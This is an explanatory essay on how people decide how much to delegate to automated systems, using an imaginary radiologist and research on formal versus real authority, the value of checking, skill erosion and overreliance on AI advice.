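# Whether people can judge how much to delegate to automated systems, and how they would know how much they have handed over

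## What is handed over when an automated system decides?

People delegate to an automated system when they let it decide or do something they could have decided or done themselves. For example, a pilot lets an autopilot hold altitude, a loan officer lets a program score applications, and an office worker lets a chatbot draft a reply. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, have studied such delegation in cockpits and control rooms, then in hospitals, and more recently in the use of general-purpose AI.

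Some definitions of automation are broader than others. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, covers functions that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform. A textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, also called *Automation*, includes functions that a machine performs only in part and functions that a person could have performed, even if nobody ever did. The broader definition suits AI better. For example, a program that searches a hospital's whole archive overnight for early signs of disease does work that doctors could have done but never had time for.

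### A signature on a scan

An imaginary radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, works at a hospital that has bought a program to mark possible tumours on chest scans and draft reports. The hospital requires her to sign every report before it goes out, and she may change any word. In the first weeks she reads each scan before she opens the draft. A year later her worklist has grown, and she opens the draft first, glances at the marked spots and signs.

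She still has *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or overturn the decision, but she has mostly lost *real authority*, effective control over it. The test is whose judgement would change the outcome if it were different. If the program's draft had said "suspicious" instead of "clear", the signed report would very likely have said "suspicious" too. The report would have stayed the same if the scan had contained something she would have noticed on a full reading, because she no longer reads scans in full.

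She may also be losing the *ability to decide unaided*, which she needs when the program fails and whenever she is supposed to catch its mistakes. And she may have lost *awareness of who is deciding*. She might well tell a colleague that she reads the scans and uses the program as a second opinion, which was true in the first weeks. The FAA standard warns that operators cannot stay aware by watching passively, and that they may lose knowledge and skill when they are less involved.

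Any of these four things can change without the others. A radiologist who teaches students every afternoon can pass all her routine scans to the program and stay as skilled as before. A newly qualified radiologist can have the right to sign without ever having acquired the skill that would make the signature meaningful. A radiologist can also be right to knowingly give up real authority over a class of scans where the program does better than she does.

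Responsibility usually follows formal authority, but it sometimes stays with a person who has neither formal nor real authority. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, used the phrase "responsibility without authority" for a pilot who must monitor a computer that finds a target, identifies it and fires by itself. He contrasted this with an arrangement in which the computer finds and identifies the target but the pilot has the right to withhold fire. How much real control that right gives the pilot depends on whether the pilot can check the identification in the time available.

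### Why the better-informed party tends to decide

The terms formal and real authority come from the economics of firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) wanted to explain why shareholders have limited control over boards and why executives so often approve whatever their divisions propose. They attribute both to differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

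In their model, a superior can carry out one of several projects, or none. A subordinate investigates the projects and recommends one. He has probability *e* of learning what every project is worth, and she has probability *E*. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. Her favorite project is worth *B* to her, and his favorite is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. Some projects are bad enough that neither of them would choose a project without knowing what it was worth.

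If the superior has learned the payoffs, she takes her own favourite whatever he says. If she has not, her best move is to accept his proposal, which is worth something to her on average, whereas a blind choice risks a serious loss. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

and the subordinate's recommendation settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose she is informed in 30 per cent of cases and he in 90 per cent. He then has real authority in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, of decisions, while she keeps the right to overrule him in every one.

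The model also shows how that share grows. The superior investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, (1 − *αe*)*B*. With a mediocre subordinate, whose *α* and *e* are both 0.5, that benefit is 0.75*B*. With a good one, whose *α* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.9, it falls to about 0.15*B*, so she has much less reason to investigate. Overload also reduces her checking, because each new subordinate makes it harder to attend to the others. When a project is urgent and loses value while she investigates, she spends less time investigating, and if *α* is high enough she approves without checking at all. None of this requires laziness. The model predicts that a radiologist with a good program, a long list and a patient waiting in the emergency room will sign without reading the scan.

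Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from forbearance, where a superior deliberately gives up control over minor choices and lets them stand, because her policy is to step in only on important ones. The two look alike in the records, since both leave an approval.

The theory has to be changed to fit a machine. Half of it concerns initiative. The subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, which compensates the superior for losing control. A scan program does not work harder when the doctor stops checking it, so the case for delegating to it has to rest on its accuracy and the time it saves her. The model's subordinate also admits when he has learned nothing, whereas a program may produce a confident-looking draft for a scan that it handles badly. And *α* has to stand for something other than ambition or perks. For example, the maker may have set the alarm threshold for a hospital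 that has different patients or tolerates a different number of false alarms.

In the model, authority is still worth something to a superior who starts out ignorant if she can verify what the subordinate shows her, because she can refuse to approve until he has ruled out the worst option. A radiologist can do a little of this when a program outlines the suspicious region and gives its measurements, but not when it gives only a probability, because she then has nothing to check.

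### Levels of automation

Engineers approached the same subject through design, asking how to divide a task between a person and a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-step scale of automation that the field still uses. The report dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles, which are partly autonomous and supervised by a human operator from a distance. The table follows the later wording of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), with scan examples added.

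| Step | What the computer does | With the chest scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the scan and writes the report |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The program lists every diagnosis that fits the image |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | It displays "probably benign" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the draft once she signs |
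| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the draft after ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the report and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It sends the report and keeps a log she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | It notifies her of the few reports that its software singles out |
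| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Reports go out and no doctor sees them |

The largest change comes between steps 5 and 6. Until then nothing happens unless the radiologist acts, but from step 6 on the report goes out unless she stops it. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate proceeds without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards. Stopping him is disruptive, so the superior intervenes only when the damage would be worse than the disruption. Recalling a report that a surgeon has already read is much more disruptive than declining to sign it.

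The scale does not fully measure how much someone has delegated, though, because its steps describe what the arrangement permits people to do rather than how they use that permission. The radiologist is at step 5 both in the first weeks, when she reads every scan before opening the draft, and a year later, when she signs after a glance.

A single scale of automation also doesn't show which parts of a task the machine performs. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it) and allowed each stage its own level of automation. They meant this as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

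The four stages show how a system can shape a decision that a person still makes. Suppose the hospital switches off the drafting function, so that the program proposes no diagnosis and sends nothing. The radiologist is back at step 1 for decision and action. But the program still sorts her worklist and picks which twenty of a scan's several hundred image slices to display first, which is information gathering. It also circles regions and attaches a probability to each, which is analysis. If a tumour lies on a slice outside the twenty and she seldom scrolls further, the program's selection will lead her to report a clear scan, even though she reasons correctly from what she sees. Asking only who makes the final call would miss this influence. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole, the party without formal authority chooses which of his findings to pass on.

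Researchers disagree about how well such schemes predict behaviour. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers find there. The scales are still useful for describing how designers have arranged a task, but they are weaker evidence of what operators will do.

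### Words for relying well and badly

*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A radiologist who thinks the program is mediocre but signs its drafts anyway, because forty patients are waiting, relies on it without trusting it much.

*Overreliance* means following the system when it is wrong, as when she signs a "clear" report although the program missed a tumour. *Underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right, as when she dismisses a correctly marked tumour as a shadow. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on the system more in cases where it is more likely to be right. For example, she accepts its drafts for ordinary lungs but reads scarred lungs herself because the program does badly on them. Accepting the right proportion of drafts does not make her reliance calibrated. If 90 of 100 drafts are correct and she accepts 90 at random,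 she can expect to sign about nine wrong drafts and reject about nine right ones.

*Complacency* is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A radiologist is complacent if she knows that a program misses one tumour in twenty but checks only one in a thousand of the scans it calls clear. Rarely checking the program's page numbering would not make her complacent. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's output as evidence in place of looking for oneself. A radiologist shows it when she reports no tumour because the program marked none, although one is visible on her screen.

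In *adaptable automation*, the user changes the level of automation during the work, as when the radiologist switches from drafted reports to markings alone for a difficult patient. In *adaptive automation*, the system changes the level itself, based on a rule or a measurement. For example, the program might start drafting reports whenever her list passes forty scans.

### Choosing how much, and knowing how much

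To choose well how much to delegate, the radiologist has to compare the program's performance with her own on the kind of scan in question and weigh the harm that errors would do. To know how much she has delegated, she needs to know whether she looked at the scan before she signed the report, and whether the report would have been different if she had seen something else. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A department head may set a sound rule that radiologists read the scan before the program's draft, and not notice a year later that he now reads the draft first. A colleague who never opens the program knows he has delegated nothing to it, but his patients might be better off if he used it.

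A radiologist learns little from ordinary work about how much she has delegated to a program. When they agree, the signed report is the same whether or not she read the scan, so she cannot tell from her record of agreement which of them decided. She would learn more from disagreements, but she can only discover one by reading the scan, which she has begun to skip. Outsiders also struggle to tell who decided; Aghion and Tirole wrote that measuring real authority was the key difficulty in testing their theory. The hospital makes an open choice about delegation once, when it installs the program and writes the rule about signatures. The radiologist then settles how much she really delegates several dozen times a day, by how long she looks at each scan, and she may never think of that as a choice.

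## How much should be delegated, and what must a person know to get it right?

Reading every scan in full is not always the best use of a radiologist's time, and if the program that drafts her reports is accurate enough, it is not best for her patients either. Whether she should check a draft before signing it depends on how often the program is right, how often she would catch its errors, how often she would introduce an error into a correct draft, how much harm a wrong report would do, and how much time and effort the check takes.

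### What one check is worth

Suppose the program outputs only "suspicious" or "clear", and is right with probability *a*. If the radiologist signs without looking, her expected loss is (1 − *a*)*L*, where *L* is the loss from a wrong report.

If she checks, she spends *c* in time and effort, and the report can still go wrong in two ways. The program may be wrong and she may miss it, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) if *d* is her chance of catching an error. Or the program may be right and she may overturn it, which has probability *af* if *f* is her chance of rejecting a correct answer. Subtracting her expected loss with the check from her expected loss without it gives the value of checking:

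(1 − *a*)·*d*·*L* − *a*·*f*·*L* − *c*

In the table, *L* is 100, *f* is 0.01 and *c* is 1. The units are arbitrary, but one wrong report is as bad as a hundred checks.

| Situation | *a* | *d* | Gain from errors caught | Loss from correct answers spoiled | Cost of the check | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist, fairly good program | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.55 |
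| Skilled radiologist, better program | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Less skilled radiologist, fairly good program | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.95 |

The skilled radiologist should check the fairly good program's results but sign the better program's results without checking. Skipping the check is neither lazy nor complacent, because the better program is above her break-even accuracy of about 96 per cent.

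Out of 1,000 drafts from the 95 per cent program, 50 are wrong. She corrects 25 of them and spoils nine or ten good ones, so accuracy rises to about 96.5 per cent. With the 98 per cent program, she corrects ten drafts and spoils nearly ten. With a 99 per cent program, she would correct five and spoil about ten, so her checking would make the reports worse even if it took no time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition for yes-or-no tasks, which is that a person improves on the system only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones.

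High stakes don't always make checking worthwhile, because *L* multiplies the harm she does as well as the good. They do when the two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose she checks only drafts marked "clear", where the program's error would be a missed tumour, with a harm of 1,000, and hers would be a false alarm, with a harm of 100. If 98 per cent of those drafts are right, checking one gains about 8.

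She could also ignore the draft and report the scan from scratch. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out when a person should accept a recommendation and when to solve the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs *β*, and solving the task costs *λ* in effort. If the person alone is right with probability *h*, accepting is better whenever the system's chance of being right is at least

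*h* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, the threshold for someone who never errs is 0.75. So even a perfect radiologist should accept some answers that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, if doing the work herself is that burdensome. If the penalty for a mistake, *β*, is 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.95.

These calculations also depend on whose losses they include. Suppose a wrong report causes a total of 100 in losses to the patient and the hospital, but the radiologist feels only 60 of it. With the 95 per cent program, a check is then worth −0.07 to her, so she skips it, although it is worth 0.55 when all the losses count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same calculation among programmers who review AI-written code. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful.

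*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. Its worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. The worker has no biases and weighs success against effort. Even so, a very small difference in the ability to verify can determine whether a worker checks the result. A better AI can also lower the quality of a weak verifier's work, as the employer values it, because the worker now finds it worthwhile to delegate a task they used to do by hand. Overestimating the AI makes this worse.

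### Knowing which cases to check

A program with a high average accuracy can be much less accurate on some kinds of case. Suppose the 95 per cent program is right on 99 per cent of ordinary lungs, which make up four-fifths of the scans, and on 79 per cent of scarred lungs, which make up the rest. The skilled radiologist loses 1.49 by checking an ordinary lung and gains 8.71 by checking a scarred one. Averaged over all scans, she gains 0.55 per scan if she checks everything and about 1.74 if she checks only the scarred lungs, which is a fifth of the work.

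So it helps her to know where the program fails as well as how often. Bansal and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate system can therefore be the better partner if it makes its mistakes where the user already knows to take over. Their experiments only partly support this. When they trained systems for teamwork, the team's expected benefit usually rose, but the benefit calculated from actual right and wrong decisions often fell.

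*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *reliance loss*, the harm of relying on a system too much or too little, from *discrimination loss*, the harm of relying on it in the wrong cases. The framework measures reliance only where the person and the system disagree, because agreement does not reveal whom the person followed. It assumes that the person records an answer before seeing the system's.

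Suppose the radiologist and the program disagree on 100 scans. Sixty show ordinary lungs, and the program is right on 54 of them. Forty show scarred lungs, and it is right on 16. If she always followed the program she would get 70 right, compared with 30 if she always followed her own reading. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two blanket policies the baseline. An ideal user who knew how often the program was right on each kind of lung would follow it on ordinary lungs and overrule it on scarred ones, and would get 78 right. This is the benchmark, so good judgement can add at most eight correct reports to the baseline.

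Now suppose she follows the program 70 times, on 55 ordinary lungs and 15 scarred ones. She can expect to get 71 reports right. Someone who followed it on the best 70 cases would get 76, and the ideal user would get 78. Of the seven reports between her and the ideal user, two are reliance loss, because she followed the program ten times too often, and five are discrimination loss, because she didn't choose the best 70 cases. Telling her to trust the program less would recover at most two reports, and could easily recover none if she overruled it on the wrong cases.

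Bansal and other researchers gave people law-school admission questions and advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The researchers suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is uncertain because the main analysis compares participants with an ideal user who knows the experiment's data perfectly, and nobody could do that well on new questions. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

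They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from human judgement, and participants would have done better by always following the AI.

An intervention can therefore reduce overreliance without improving people's judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions. All three reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong.

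### Errors that the person shares with the system

The quantities *d* and *f* describe the radiologist herself, so to know them she needs *metaknowledge*, which is knowledge, case by case, of what one knows and can do. She might estimate *d* from how many tumours she finds working alone, but that estimate would usually be too generous.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 tumours are plain and 100 are faint. She finds 95 per cent of the plain ones and 40 per cent of the faint ones, about 90 per cent overall. The program misses 50, of which 45 are faint. She would catch fewer than 23 of those 50, so her *d* is about 0.46 rather than 0.9. The more her weaknesses resemble the program's, the fewer of its misses she will catch. A second reader who is less skilled overall could be more useful if he were good at finding faint tumours.

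Huang and colleagues assume that once a worker has noticed an error, the chance of getting the task right doesn't depend on what the AI produced. This is too optimistic when the same cases are hard for both the worker and the AI. Replacing the human checker with another AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can have the same blind spots.

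Estimating *d* from real work is possible but needs more data than most people have. Huang and colleagues illustrated the method with one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone got 17 right, the program got 14, and the clinician with the program got 15. From this they inferred that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the program's errors. One more correct reading with the program would have doubled that figure. Their model also has no equivalent of *f*, so the clinician may have caught more errors but spoiled some correct answers.

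### When lost skill makes further delegation correct

The skilled radiologist with the 95 per cent program gains 0.55 from each check. If she falls out of practice and her *d* drops to 0.2, she loses 0.95 on each check, even though the program is no better and a wrong report does just as much harm. By her own reckoning, she is right to stop checking once her *d* falls below 0.39. After she stops, she gets even less practice, so the case for checking is likely to weaken further.

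The order of events can therefore matter as much as the present facts. Suppose the program starts at 98 per cent accuracy and she correctly stops checking its drafts. A year later the hospital buys a new scanner, and the program's accuracy falls to 95 per cent. With her old skill she should start checking again, but her *d* is now 0.2, so she is right to keep signing without checking. A colleague who had kept in practice should check the same drafts.

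Several recent models reproduce this pattern. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person delegates more when the AI outperforms them, and their unused skill gradually declines. Neither process alone would do the same long-run harm as the two combined. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats lost skill as a switching cost, like the cost of moving to another supplier. The user faces this cost when they stop using AI, not when they adopt it, and it grows the longer they use AI.

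The calculation for a single scan leaves out the practice she gets from checking. At 98 per cent accuracy, a check loses 0.98 on the current scan, but it would still be worth making if it preserved skill worth more than that on later scans. A series of skipped checks can therefore be a mistake even if each skip is correct for its own scan.

Unfortunately, practice becomes harder to get as the system improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how far to keep a worker engaged in a task that AI mostly performs. Let *h* be the worker's engagement, from 0 to 1, and *π* the chance that the AI fails. For a worker below the model's benchmark level, skill fades in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*)(1 − *π*) and grows in proportion to *φhπ*(1 − *π*), where *γ* and *φ* are the rates of forgetting and learning. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which requires

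*h* = *γ*/(*γ* + *φπ*)

If the two rates are the same and the AI fails in 20 per cent of cases, the worker has to stay about 83 per cent engaged. If it fails in 2 per cent, the figure is about 98 per cent. The worker has to be more engaged as failures become rarer, even though each check is then worth less.

All these results depend on the assumption that unused skills fade. Some evidence supports this, for example from experienced endoscopists who used AI routinely. Some models use a very strong version of the assumption. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), for example, treats AI help and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more help means less effort and, in the long run, less skill. It can also be sensible to let a skill fade if the system is accurate and always available and the person has better things to practise.

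### Why a clean record proves little

The radiologist also has to know *a*, and the obvious way to learn it is from experience. If the program errs at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* correct drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* drafts without an error, 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when *n* is above 30.

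After 300 drafts without an error, an error rate of 1 per cent is still possible. Whether that matters depends on the stakes. If she never spoils a correct answer, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above *c*/(*dL*). With *L* at 100 and *d* at 0.5, that threshold is 2 per cent, and 150 drafts without an error are enough to rule out a higher rate. With *L* at 10,000, the threshold is 0.02 per cent, and she would need 15,000 drafts without an error, more than a year's work at forty scans a day. People can learn from ordinary experience whether to check for common, minor errors, but not whether to check for rare, disastrous ones.

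Even 300 cases may be weaker evidence than they seem. If she catches only half of the program's errors, she could check 300 drafts and find nothing wrong even with an error rate of 2 per cent. If only 15 of those drafts showed scarred lungs, the error rate on scarred lungs could be as high as 18 per cent. Drafts that she signed without checking don't count at all, because she would learn of errors in them only if someone told her, perhaps when a tumour appeared months later at another hospital.

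A check can therefore be worth making for the information it provides, but not always. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tests how well AI models decide whether to rely on imperfect partners, includes 74 scenarios with a known best choice about checking. Skipping the check was best in 32 of them. In one, checking added a loss of 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. In other scenarios, checking less at the start meant missing information that would have improved later decisions.

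The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit rather than a best guess, so she shouldn't simply use it as the error rate in the checking formula. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions when used in later calculations, and recommend using all available information instead. For the radiologist, this would include the maker's trials and results from other hospitals, provided their patients and scanners resemble hers.

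O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, points out that the rule also requires independent cases and a constant error rate. An update to the program can change the error rate overnight, and users of general-purpose AI face this often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 between February and April 2026. Someone who had collected 300 error-free cases with one of these models would have had only indirect evidence about the next model's error rate.

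### Checking long pieces of work

The difficulty of checking an answer or recommendation varies widely between settings and between people. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that a chatbot user can often look up a fact in another source within moments, whereas in many professional settings independent verification is practically impossible at the time of the decision. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models shoppers who receive product recommendations. In the model, shoppers with low checking costs verify the recommendations, and those with high costs accept them blindly as long as that is better than refusing.

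Checking AI output takes a long time when the work is substantial professional work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with professionals on tasks from their jobs, estimates how long an expert needs to review a piece of AI work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used *GDPval*'s figures to calculate how much time AI could save. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, but graders preferred its draft to the expert's in only 39 per cent of cases. If the expert reviewed every draft and redid the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average would be about 360 minutes per task, roughly a tenth less than without AI.

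Later models may produce better drafts, but reviewing them will still take time. If an expert still reviews every output at the same speed, even a perfect and instantaneous model makes the work only 3.7 times faster. Without review, GPT-5 was already about 90 times faster. The temptation to skip review is therefore strong, and skipping it may be right when the drafts are good enough.

Tasks are also getting longer. METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). If review took the same share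 of the time as in GDPval, checking a 16-hour task would take more than four hours.

That share may not hold for longer tasks. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done largely by AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. A person who does the work comes to understand it along the way, but someone who checks it afterwards has to reconstruct the reasoning before looking for the flaw. Software can sometimes do much of the checking, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes work that a machine can check from work such as reports and product strategy, where human review grows in proportion to the size of the task. A computer can score most of METR's tasks, so its time horizons are little guide to how long a person would need to check messier work.

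Checking can still be worthwhile when it costs more. At the 50 per cent time horizon, the system fails half the time, so with *L* at 100, *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.01, a check is worth making at any cost below 24.5. Mistakes in a long project may also cost more than mistakes in a short one. The decision is harder when most outputs are fine, errors are still expensive, and a competent check takes hours. Catalini and colleagues predict that such cases will multiply, because computing power makes the work cheaper while verification still depends on scarce experts and on how long the results take to show. In their model, firms then find it profitable to use unverified output even where the resulting harm to others outweighs the savings. This prediction is theoretical, and it would weaken if better tests made checking cheaper as quickly as AI makes the work cheaper.

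## How well do people decide when to rely on a system?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether people can judge a system's accuracy and their own well enough to rely on the system in the right cases. In some experiments participants accept most of the system's wrong answers, and in others they reject good advice.

### Trust in the system and confidence in oneself

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with occasional faults. The operators could control the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own control, and otherwise worked by hand.

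This is a sensible rule when effort doesn't matter, but someone who follows it will still choose badly if either belief is wrong.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. As participants watched it perform, their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. Someone who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

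Slow updating can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the evidence should lower her estimate to 60. If she moves only halfway, to 75, she relies on it too much. If she starts at 60 and the evidence should raise her estimate to 90, moving halfway also leaves her at 75, and she relies on it too little.

Researchers disagree about how much people's self-confidence affects their reliance on AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that it may matter more than confidence in the AI. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI mattered most. When those beliefs were held constant, self-confidence also reduced reliance according to their abstract, but it did not predict delegation according to their introduction.

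### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to contradict each other about whether people like taking advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had done better than the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had participants estimate a number, read some advice and then revise their estimate. Participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from other people.

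Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can both be true, because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm err, whereas the participants who appreciated algorithms had generally not seen their errors. Reliance also depends on whether the alternative to the algorithm is a stranger's judgement or one's own. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective.

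Expertise also affects how people use advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. It also cites evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more likely to follow incorrect advice.

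Newer experiments with chatbots point more towards a preference for algorithmic advice. In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with either an AI or another person. The AI advisers persuaded them 83 per cent of the time, and the human advisers 65 per cent. But such a preference doesn't show that people rely on AI the right amount, because someone can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a stranger's and still give it too little.

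### Not knowing which answers are wrong

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested delegation more directly. People and an AI classified images, and the AI was more accurate overall. In one arrangement, the AI classified the images it could label with high confidence and passed the rest to a person. In another, the person decided whether to classify each image or pass it to the AI.

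When the AI delegated images to a person, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. There was no such gain when the person delegated to the AI. Participants lacked metaknowledge, meaning they could not tell well enough which images they would get wrong, so they delegated the wrong ones. Aversion to algorithms did not explain the lack of gain, because participants seemed to appreciate the AI's help and tried to follow a sensible strategy.

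A made-up example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a person would classify 70 of 100 images correctly, and the AI gets 80 per cent of any group of images right. The person passes 30 images to the AI, which gets 24 right.

| How well the person picks the 30 images | Right among the 70 kept | Right among the 30 passed on | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks exactly the 30 they would get wrong | 70 | 24 | 94 |
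| Picks 15 of the 30 they would get wrong | 55 | 24 | 79 |
| Picks at random | 49 | 24 | 73 |

The AI would get 80 of the 100 images right if it handled them all. So a person who can identify half of their own mistakes does slightly worse by choosing which images to delegate than by delegating all of them.

People can also be wrong about their ability in general. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 participants AI advice on logical reasoning questions. Those who overrated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial helped participants judge themselves more accurately. It improved reliance among those who had overrated themselves, but may have worsened it among those who had underrated themselves.

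These difficulties may help explain a result from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results looked more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

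People with AI generally did better than people without it. But for a person and an AI together to do better than the stronger of the two alone, the person has to know when to go with the weaker one's judgment. The meta-analysis includes experiments with older AI systems. Newer systems are stronger on many tasks, which would tend to make it harder for a person to improve a decision.

### Accepting wrong answers

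*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, on "cognitive surrender", its term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

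Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly, including those where they didn't open the chatbot.

| Group | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
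|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 3, no payment per answer or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the paper's Study 1, participants accepted the wrong answer in 79.8 per cent of the trials in which they opened the chatbot and it was set to be wrong. Across all the studies, they accepted the wrong answer in 73.2 per cent of such trials, rejected it and found the right one in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in 7.1 per cent. These are percentages of those trials, not of people or of all questions.

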